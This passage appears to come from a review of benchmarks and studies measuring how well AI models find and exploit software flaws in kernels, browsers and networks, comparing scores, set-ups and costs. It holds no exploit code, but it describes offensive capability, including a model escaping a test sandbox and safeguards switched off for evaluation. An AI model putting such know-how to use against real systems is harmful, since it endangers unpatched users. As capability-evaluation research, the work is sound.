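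The benchmark has 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws. In the 25 Linux tasks, the agent must find the kernel's address in memory, redirect the kernel to a chosen address, or read or change a marked piece of kernel memory. In all 20 Windows tasks, it must write a chosen value to a chosen place in kernel memory. The verifier picks new random targets for each run, so neither a crash nor an old exploit with fixed values counts. Each agent gets one attempt, with at most 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows.

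Jang and colleagues ran every task in two versions. In both, the agent receives the patch and a description of the flaw; in one, it also receives a reference proof of concept. The proof of concept shows how to trigger the flaw and, unlike a bare triggering input, may also show how to arrange memory beforehand or what order to do things in.

Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code did best of the 11 pairings of model and agent software. Without the proof of concept, it solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and one of the 20 Windows tasks. With the proof of concept, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks, or 31 of 45 in total. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex went from five Linux tasks to 12, and from one Windows task to seven.

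On Linux, the agents often triggered the flaw but failed to obtain the required primitive. Opus 4.6 caused a kernel fault in 21 of the 25 tasks without a proof of concept but obtained the primitive in only 14. GPT-5.4 caused a fault in 17 and obtained the primitive in five. Several weaker models in ExploitBench stalled at the same point. On Windows, the agents usually failed earlier, and Opus 4.6 crashed the system in only five of the 20 tasks.

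Jang and colleagues warn against concluding that Windows is much harder for language models than Linux, or much better defended, because the two halves of the benchmark differ in nearly every other respect as well. Every Windows task, but no Linux task, requires a precise write to memory. The agents could read the Linux source code but had to work from compiled programs on Windows. The debugging tools, virtual machine setups, verifiers and limits on tool use also differed. A fair comparison of the operating systems would have to change one of these at a time.

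More effort might have narrowed the gap. For five of the failed Windows tasks, the researchers raised the limit to 600 tool calls and revised the instructions. The agent solved one of them, at call 317. Because they made both changes at once, the researchers don't credit the success to the higher limit alone.

The agent software also affected the results. On Linux, with a proof of concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, although the tools, instructions and limits were the same. On Windows, it solved five in Claude Code and six in OpenCode.

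The models tested on KEX-bench date from early 2026, and the strongest of them, Opus 4.6, solved about a tenth as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos Preview. KEX-bench is therefore a poor guide to what the best models could do when it came out.

The two benchmarks also produced very different results for the same model. Opus 4.6 solved one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks when given a triggering input, but 23 of KEX-bench's 25 Linux tasks when given a reference proof of concept. KEX-bench's tasks require less, come with the patch as well, and use flaws that Jang and colleagues chose because a particular primitive was achievable. Either result alone would give a misleading idea of how good Opus 4.6 is at attacking kernels.

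### Starting from the patch

On the day a patch comes out, an attacker usually has the patch and a short advisory, but no input that triggers the vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models under roughly these conditions, with the company's safeguards off.

The first set consisted of 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models were given the changed code, the component's name, a severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. They had three tries at each stage. Mythos Preview produced inputs that triggered 14 of the flaws, then wrote working exploits for eight, starting from triggering inputs that models had produced. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and exploited two. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each.

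Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, and for these flaws the median wait was 19 days. An attacker who could work this fast would have had most of that wait to use the exploit.

The second set consisted of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, all disclosed after the models' training data ended. The models had no source code and worked from the old and new versions of the compiled programs, a list of the functions that differed, and Microsoft's advisory. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws. For eight of those, it also wrote a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. No other model produced a complete exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

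Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code without a proof of concept, crashed Windows in one of the 20 KEX-bench tasks. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, it did so for 13 of 21 flaws. The two studies used different flaws and different set-ups. Xiao and colleagues allowed three tries, prepared the comparison of old and new programs in advance, and configured the machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred. Such a large difference for the same model supports the view that the Windows results in KEX-bench reflect the particular configurations tested more than any general resistance of Windows.

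Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and wrote a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues argue that such ratings are made with human attackers in mind and may need to change. One full exploit is weak evidence that the ratings are wrong, since a crash alone doesn't contradict them. The results are stronger evidence for patching quickly whatever the rating.

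Anthropic was testing its own models here. In the Firefox runs, the models attacked the JavaScript engine outside the browser, as in ExploitGym's V8 tests. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### How the information supplied changes the score

The table compares what each test gives the model. "Best result" is the result of the strongest model in that test. The number of tries and the definition of success vary from row to row.

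| Test | Description of the flaw | Patch | Triggering input | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, description withheld | No | No | No | 1 of 15 exploited |
| Fang and colleagues, main test | Yes | No | No | 13 of 15 exploited |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Component and severity only | Yes | No, the models made their own | 8 of 18 exploited |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Yes | Yes, as compiled programs | No | 8 of 21 exploited |
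| ExploitBench | Yes | Yes | No | 18 of 41 exploited |
| KEX-bench, without proof of concept | Yes | Yes | No | 15 of 45 primitives |
| KEX-bench, with proof of concept | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes with more | 31 of 45 primitives |
| ExploitGym, mitigations off | Yes | No | Yes | 157 of 898 exploited |

ExploitGym has one of the lowest scores in the table even though it supplies a triggering input, probably because of the flaws it includes. Hundreds of them may never have been exploited by anyone, while the smaller tests use a few dozen flaws that researchers picked individually. ExploitGym also allowed only one attempt, while several of the other tests allowed three or more.

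The effect of this information can be measured only by comparing results within the same test. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the description raised the number of successes from one to 13. In KEX-bench, the proof of concept roughly doubled the best pairing's score, from 15 to 31, and tripled the number of successes across all 11 pairings, from 37 to 113 out of 495 attempts.

The KEX-bench results also suggest that a proof of concept often helped Opus 4.6 with the work that comes after causing a fault, perhaps by showing how the kernel's memory had to be arranged. On Linux, the proof of concept raised the model's score by nine tasks, but there were only four tasks in which it had failed to cause a fault without one. It had therefore already caused a fault by itself in at least five of the newly solved tasks. Some of these gains may be luck, as each version had a single run.

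The most informative test depends on whose situation is being studied. ExploitGym matches that of a developer whose bug-finding tool has just reported a crash, and who has a triggering input but no patch. The tests by Xiao and colleagues are closer to the situation of an attacker on the day a patch is released. A test that supplies everything at once doesn't represent either situation well, but it is useful for finding out which stage a model fails at.

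### Scores from later in 2026

The laboratories have since reported much higher ExploitGym scores. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model succeeded on 42.4% of tasks. It also gives scores of 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. The two Mythos results are listed under the name Fable, which is the same model with more safeguards.

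If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, 42.4% is about 380 of them. Together, the models in the original study solved only 239, so many of the flaws that no model exploited in May were exploitable.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task in their main runs, while OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with no time limit, though it says that lifting a six-hour limit made little difference for models this fast. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in the original paper but scored 25.95% in figures that OpenAI released in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Part of the apparent progress since May therefore comes from changes in the test.

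The June figures also included 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI built for security work and released only to verified defenders. GPT-6 Astra scored only three points higher, so the more important change between June and September may be that a general-purpose model could now match a specialised one.

New models may also score higher on old flaws because they could have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026, and it scored 39%, compared with 100% on the original ExploitBench. Some of the new flaws may not allow code execution, so the highest possible score is probably below 100%.

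OpenAI's comparison has no ExploitGym scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2 because it predates both models. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is better at discovering vulnerabilities, which is a different skill from exploiting known ones.

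## Finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities

In all the tests covered so far, the researchers knew about the flaw before the model started work. An attacker looking for an unknown vulnerability has no advisory, patch or crashing input, and can't be sure the code contains a usable flaw. If the search finds nothing, the attacker can't tell whether the code is sound or the search missed something.

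Before it can start building an exploit, a model searching for an unknown vulnerability has to choose where to look, since a browser has thousands of source files and most are of little use to an attacker. It then has to recognise a mistake that experienced programmers have overlooked, often for years, and judge whether the mistake is exploitable before spending hours on it.

A model may do well at one of these steps and badly at the next. *FrontierCyber*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, gives several reasons why finding a flaw may not lead to an attack. The faulty code may not run in the version people actually use, an attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into anything useful.

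The advantage of testing a model on unknown flaws is that it can't have read the answers during training. But nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, so there is no maximum score. The result also depends partly on luck and on which software is chosen.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

In October 2024 an agent called Big Sleep, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team for finding such flaws, believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

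The Big Sleep team gave its agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. The team thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because the agent could start from a concrete theory. The flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it had started from, so the agent did some of the searching itself.

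The agent found an input that triggered the flaw but went no further. The program was a test build of SQLite, and one of the build's extra safety checks halted it. The team judged that the flaw was probably exploitable in an ordinary build, which lacks that check, but did not report an exploit. The agent had only a vague idea of what was wrong before the crash, but explained it much more clearly afterwards.

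The team also looked for the same flaw by fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. This is only limited evidence against older tools. SQLite's regular fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because the usual set-ups left out the affected feature or used an older version of it. Google Project Zero thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as good as its agent at finding vulnerabilities.

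### The Firefox experiments

By early 2026, models had become much better at finding flaws. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. The model reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. By the time people had checked and submitted it, the model had produced 50 more crashing inputs.

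In total, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that all 112 described real bugs, though not all affected security.

Anthropic then tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found. The researchers gave the model the flaws they had already reported and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, which would have stopped these exploits in the real Firefox. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

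A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported the same experiment with Mythos Preview. The model wrote a working exploit 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register, a step short of a full exploit. The test environment, which Jang and colleagues call "mitigation-free", imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, again without the sandbox or other layered defences.

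The 181 is a count of successful attempts, not flaws. The whole project with Mozilla produced only 112 reports, so Mythos Preview must have exploited some flaws more than once. Opus 4.6 had already found these flaws, and Mozilla had since patched them. The experiment therefore tested Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws it was given, not its ability to find them. Mythos Preview was far better at this task than Opus 4.6, which had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

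### Mythos Preview's own searches

In another test by Carlini and colleagues, the models also had to search for vulnerabilities. Each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched programs. Far more often, it reached only one of the two lowest steps, which it did 595 times.

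A search for vulnerabilities can cost much more than the run that succeeds. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash a machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

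Mythos Preview could exploit only some of the flaws it found. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and, with no human help after the initial request, wrote an exploit that gave a remote attacker full control of a server. It also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, combining two to four flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases. It found a flaw in software that separates the virtual machines on a server, but couldn't exploit it.

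For several browsers, the model found the flaws and obtained primitives on its own. The researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. One result was a web page that could write to the operating system's kernel, which shows what the model could do with expert help rather than alone.

Outsiders could check little of this when Anthropic published it in April 2026, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and the company withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports and exploits, which can later prove that it had the documents at the time, but not that they were correct. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. This suggests the model judges severity well, at least among reports that had already passed Anthropic's filtering.

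Finding and exploiting flaws was easier in small programs. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The models had to find the flaw in each contract and use it to steal money in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, with up to eight tries at each, and took a simulated $35 million. The flaws became public only after the models' training data ended. But every contract contained a flaw, which is not guaranteed in a real search.

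### FrontierCyber

Most of these results come from software the researchers chose, with no fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Irregular designed its FrontierCyber benchmark to provide one. Each challenge gives an agent a real system, such as a database, a router, a phone or image-reading software, and a goal, such as reading a protected file. The agent has a fixed starting position and a fixed budget of time or tokens. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agent where to look. As in ExploitGym, the agent succeeds by recovering a hidden secret.

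Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular predicts how difficult each challenge will be based on how much scrutiny the software has had, how strong its mitigations are and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It then sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 challenges.

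| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor. Its successes included finding a flaw in a widely used database system that let it run code on the server, and another in an up-to-date phone.

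The predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in the first three bands, and both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, but there were only seven. If these had been no harder for GPT-6 Astra than the Hard ones, it would still have had about a 3% chance of failing all seven. They probably are harder, but some may have no solution, since Irregular planted no flaws.

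GPT-6 Astra's total of 86 is not a count of unknown vulnerabilities, because some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws to test whether a model can exploit them. Even an attack on current software may use a flaw that its maintainers know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an earlier round of tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a sandboxed program. The model noticed that the developers had added a fix to the source code 55 minutes before the test began, and it worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable. It had a working exploit about four hours into the test. The developers released the fix four days later. The model chose where to look and recognised the flaw, but the developers' fix gave it a strong hint.

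GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in that earlier round and 34 of 226 in the later one. The difference does not show that the model improved, because the set of challenges had changed. Irregular also warns against comparing results from different versions or dates, because a challenge can become easier once a flaw or technique is public.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on unknown flaws with an internal benchmark called Sandbox Bench, described in the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The benchmark has 22 targets of the kinds that OpenAI uses in its own systems: programs that run other code, read files, or control what network traffic may leave a system. The models had the source code and, as in FrontierCyber, had to recover a secret.

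GPT-6 Astra broke into ten of the 22 targets: four of the five programs that run code, five of the 14 that read files and one of the three that control traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. All but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. OpenAI describes the targets as a first layer of defence, with further containment around them in its real systems.

During a test on OpenAI's set of known, recent V8 flaws, GPT-6 Astra discovered two others that nobody had reported and used them in its exploits.

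The most demanding tests used real software with its defences in place, including a browser and an operating system kernel, neither of which OpenAI names. The model had source code, compiled versions, standard research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. Security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not allow them to offer ideas or steer the research. The model therefore worked without the help a human expert would normally give an agent, such as suggesting promising areas and stopping it from pursuing dead ends.

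After 29 hours, the model had a working multi-step attack on the browser that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the mitigations in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. In the operating system, the model found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours had used one to raise an ordinary user's privileges. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

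### Did GPT-6 Astra break hardened targets?

Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI includes this finding in its system card, directly after its own account of breaking into a hardened browser and operating system. The tests differed in several ways, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the results differed.

| | OpenAI's expert-led tests | FrontierCyber |
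|---|---|---|
| Targets | A browser, an operating-system kernel and possibly others | 226 challenges on many kinds of system |
| Time | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the kernel | A fixed budget for each challenge, size not given |
| Internet | Web access | No public internet access |
| Human help | Supervision and checking, but no ideas | Not described |
| Defences | Official browser release; operating system in a "hardened configuration" | Production defences where the test environment supported them |

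The budget could explain much of the conflict. If all 64 copies of the model had worked on the browser for the full 41 hours, they would have used about 2,600 hours of agent time, but OpenAI doesn't report the actual total. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges, so spending that much time on each would be expensive. If Irregular allowed less than a day per challenge, GPT-6 Astra would have failed OpenAI's browser test under the same limit.

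Web access may also have helped, because it lets a model read a product's documentation, earlier research on similar flaws and perhaps the developers' latest changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's success with the 55-minute-old fix shows how useful a recent change can be. The amount of human help probably matters less. After the model's first success against the browser, OpenAI's experts told it that it had more to do, but only because they had found that the target was weaker than intended.

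The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Neither defines the word precisely or lists the mitigations that were on. In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-6 Astra exploited an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox around web content, so this was not a success against a fully hardened browser. If most of the browser challenges were like this one, we could infer little about browsers from Irregular's finding. It is also unclear whether "fully hardened" refers to the seven Elite challenges or to another group.

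Testers could also reasonably disagree about whether one of Anthropic's exploits succeeded against a hardened target. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's exploits for unknown flaws were "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". In the FreeBSD case, the system's usual defences were on, but the ones that normally block this kind of attack happened not to apply to the faulty code.

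The two findings about GPT-6 Astra are compatible. One confirmed success shows that an attack is possible, so OpenAI's tests are better evidence that the model can defeat some well-defended software when it has source code, web access and a day or two. They are poor evidence of how often it would succeed, because OpenAI describes two successes without saying how many other targets it tried or whether any earlier runs failed. FrontierCyber is better suited to measuring a success rate, but Irregular doesn't say how many attempts were made on fully hardened targets, and zero successes in five attempts would be much weaker evidence than zero in fifty.

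It would help settle the matter to know which mitigations were on in each test, how many fully hardened targets Irregular included, and how long the model had to attack them. The most direct check would be to give GPT-6 Astra one of those targets under OpenAI's conditions. Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's two exploits because the company is withholding details that could put unpatched systems at risk.

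In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute describes a more recent test on a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. But a set-up error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching for intruders. Attackers can also get through a network with stolen passwords or badly set permissions, without exploiting any software flaw. These results don't show whether a model could defeat the fully hardened targets in FrontierCyber.

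## Why large codebases are difficult

Language models have written working exploits for V8 and the Linux kernel, which each have millions of lines of code. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Lee and colleagues, who described large codebases as a weak point of language models in 2024. In explaining the design of PathSentinel, their tool for finding flaws in how Android apps handle files, they wrote that this weakness can make it harder for models to write complete exploits directly from the code.

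### The argument

Lee and colleagues did not explain their reasoning in full, but it is probably as follows. An exploit depends on facts from many parts of a program: where outside input enters, which checks it must pass, how it reaches the faulty code and what lies nearby in memory. In a large codebase, these facts are spread across many files. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, far less than a large codebase contains. The model will therefore miss some of the facts it needs, and its exploit will fail.

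The facts relevant to an exploit are scattered across a large codebase. Lee and colleagues describe a contacts app with 54 entry points that accept outside input, where only some of the routes through the code end in a file operation. Models also have limited context windows. Together, these points show that large codebases are difficult for models only if a model must see all the code at once to find the few facts that matter, and that assumption is doubtful.

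### What the 2024 claim was based on

Lee and colleagues cite two works for their claim about codebases. One is *Application of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Software Engineering*, a 2023 blog post by Ozkaya, Carleton and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It discusses in general terms what language models could mean for software development and where more research is needed.

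The other does contain experiments, but on short pieces of code. In *A Case Study of Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT recognised a sorting algorithm with random strings in place of the names, even when the researchers split it into three functions. It could therefore follow data between functions on a small scale. ChatGPT also found a buffer overflow in a short program and proposed an exploit that was right in concept but didn't work.

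The main weakness the researchers found was dependence on the names used in code. ChatGPT could not usefully review programming exercises after they obscured the code. They also retrained CodeBERT, a smaller model for analysing code, and a closely related model on code with altered names. In a test of matching Java code to written descriptions, accuracy fell from 70% to 17% when random strings replaced all the names. This limitation is unrelated to the size of a codebase.

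The study's closest evidence for the claim is that ChatGPT missed a flaw involving several smart contracts at once. But ChatGPT also missed every recent smart-contract attack the researchers tried, so the failure may have had little to do with the code being spread out.

*Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications* (2023) lists a limited ability to process long code among ChatGPT's weaknesses. The standard version of GPT-4 launched that year with a context window of about 8,000 tokens, enough for perhaps 800 lines of code.

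By the time of the PathSentinel paper, this had already changed. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemini and cited the Gemini 1.5 report, whose title includes the phrase "millions of tokens of context". Their small experiment with the model compared simple cases with ones that involved links between Android components, but did not vary codebase size. The claim that size itself was the problem therefore had little direct evidence, though it could still have been true.

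### Five different difficulties

Someone who says a model can't handle a large codebase may mean any of five things. The code may not fit in the context window. If it does fit, the model may overlook a detail it would have noticed in a shorter input. It may fail to find the relevant code. If it finds the code, it may be unable to follow data and control across files, which means working out which function calls which and under what conditions an attacker's input reaches the faulty line. Finally, it may be unable to build the software, run it and keep track of its own work over several hours.

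These difficulties have different remedies. A bigger context window only helps fit the code in. Search tools help a model locate code, and a debugger helps it follow what the code does. A model with an unlimited window could still fail because of any of the other four difficulties, so a failure on a large project is by itself weak evidence of which one caused it.

### How much code fits in a window

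The number of context windows that a codebase would fill is

N = L × t / W

where L is the number of lines, t is the number of tokens per line and W is the size of the window in tokens. The table again takes t as ten and W as one million. Most of the line counts come from three benchmarks that report the size of their projects: Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-BENCH*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, and Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*. The figure for the Linux kernel is a round number that includes comments and blank lines.

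| Codebase | Lines | Tokens | Windows filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEX-Bench, median project | 272,791 | 2.7 million | 2.7 |
| CyberGym, median project | 387,491 | 3.9 million | 3.9 |
| CyberGym-E2E, median project | 613,227 | 6.1 million | 6.1 |
| CyberGym-E2E, largest project | 7,481,958 | 75 million | 75 |
| Linux kernel | about 40 million | 400 million | 400 |

Ten tokens per line is an estimate. At five tokens per line, the kernel would still fill 200 windows, and the median projects would still not fit in one. At ten tokens per line, a window ten times larger would hold the median projects but only a fortieth of the kernel.

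Filling the window would also be expensive, which is a good reason not to load a whole project even when it fits. An agent normally reprocesses its whole record at each turn, so 100 turns with a full window of a million tokens would mean processing 100 million tokens.

### Why a model need not read everything

One counterargument is that human experts don't read whole codebases either. An agent can search for a name, open the few files that contain it, and run the program to check its ideas.

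In an example from Wang, Shi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had to trigger a flaw in an image-processing program. The description of the flaw named the faulty function. The agent searched for that name, read about 150 lines of one source file and found a sample image of the right type among the project's test files. Its first attempt failed, but its second crashed the program. The paper doesn't show the agent trying to read the rest of the code.

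Stronger models also work with a small part of the code at a time. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to trigger flaws in V8 and other large programs. GPT-5.5 used an average of 12.7 million tokens over 93 turns on each V8 task, or about 137,000 tokens per turn. Most of these must be earlier material that the model reprocessed, because no model writes that much in a turn. V8 has millions of lines of code, or tens of millions of tokens. GPT-5.5 therefore typically had less than 1% of the codebase in its context at a time, yet it triggered almost half of the flaws.

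Older tools can narrow the search further, so a language model that starts from their results has far less to read. PathSentinel traced 5,537 possible routes from an input to a file operation in the apps it analysed. After it ruled out routes that an attacker couldn't use, 177 remained, about 3%.

Searching the code and running it therefore largely remove the need to fit it in the context window. The agent can also keep its inputs fairly short, so it depends less on using very long inputs well. The other difficulties remain. An agent can search for a function's name only if it has some reason to look for that function, and a text search can miss connections that the program makes only when it runs, such as a call to a function whose address it has just computed.

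Running the program reveals many of these connections. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley let agents change V8's source code and rebuild it to investigate problems, although the changes did not carry over to the versions used for grading. An agent could therefore test a guess about the engine instead of deducing the answer from the code. But a test run shows only what happens with one input. The agent still has to work out which other input would send the program down the route it needs.

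An agent that searches carelessly can also fill its context window with the results. Wang, Shi and colleagues list this among the common failures in their tests, where agents sometimes printed very large files in full.

### Triggering flaws in whole projects

CyberGym has 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects, nearly all of them in C or C++. They come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. In the main version of the test, the agent gets the project's source code and a description of the flaw (median length 24 words). It must trigger the flaw by producing an input that crashes the program before the patch but not after it. It does not have to turn that crash into an exploit.

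Scores have risen quickly. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the flaws, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning succeeded on 22.0% of a sample of 300. A web summary of Anthropic's later results, also titled *CyberGym*, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, with one attempt per flaw. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, several companies now claim more than 90%.

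depthfirst, which does its own research on AI security tools, argues that the main test is no longer informative at the top. Some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark itself, such as descriptions that don't match the patch or inputs that trigger a different flaw. This seems right, and it has misled people. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, nearly saturated benchmarks are one explanation for why some observers thought GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, which was in fact much better at developing exploits.

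At 83%, a codebase of several hundred thousand lines is clearly no longer much of an obstacle when the model has a description. But the description usually indicates roughly where the flaw is and what causes it, so the main test demands little searching. Wang, Shi and colleagues measured the effect by giving GPT-4.1 different amounts of information:

| Information given, besides the code | Flaws triggered by GPT-4.1 |
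|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Description | 9.4% |
| Description and the functions active at the crash | 13.1% |
| All of these and the patch | 17.1% |

Better information about the location produced a large relative improvement, but GPT-4.1 still failed on 83% of the flaws when it had the exact location and the patch. For that model, getting an input through the program to the faulty code was a larger problem than locating the code.

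Success rates were also lower for flaws that need longer inputs to trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 55% of the flaws whose known triggering input was shorter than ten bytes, but on only 10% to 15% of those that needed 100 bytes or more. The researchers explain that programs which take longer inputs usually process them in more complicated ways. The agent must then satisfy more conditions to reach the flaw, and it has more input to write correctly.

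SEC-bench Pro uses harder software. Its current version covers 344 known flaws: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the type of flaw, the kind of error to cause and the names of the source files or folders to examine, but no description of what is wrong. It has 90 minutes and may not use fuzzing. As in CyberGym, it only has to trigger the flaw.

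| Model | V8 (103) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux kernel (137) | All (344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 201 (58%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 134 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 106 (31%) |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 (4%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 (2%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (1%) |

The three strongest models did best on the kernel, although it is much the largest of the three targets, which suggests that size is not the main difficulty. Lee, Liu and colleagues explain this by how an attacker reaches the flaws. A program makes requests to the kernel through a fixed and well-documented set of calls, so the agent has to find the right calls and put them in the right order. In a JavaScript engine, the agent has to write a script that indirectly brings the engine's compiler and memory into a particular state.

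The comparison suggests that the code's behavior matters more than its size. It isn't a clean test of size, since the flaws differ and the agent already knows which files to look at. It also doesn't contradict ExploitGym's results, where the kernel was the hardest target, because the agent there started with an input that triggered the flaw and had to build an exploit from it.

The failed attempts support this. On the two JavaScript engines, more than 95% of the rejected inputs either caused no crash or stopped with an ordinary script error. The agents usually never got the engine into a faulty state, and they rarely crashed it in the wrong place.

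These scores are probably well below what the best current models could achieve. The researchers could not test newer Claude models because safeguards blocked the work. OpenAI has since used the benchmark to test GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6.

The measured success rate also depends heavily on how the test decides success. A language model judged each attempt from its results on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and people then checked the doubtful cases. A simple rule requiring a crash before the patch and a clean exit after it would have rejected 204 of the 464 successes in the table. CyberGym's rule is looser, since it requires only the absence of a crash after the patch, not a clean exit, but it could also wrongly reject some successes.

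### Locating a flaw without directions

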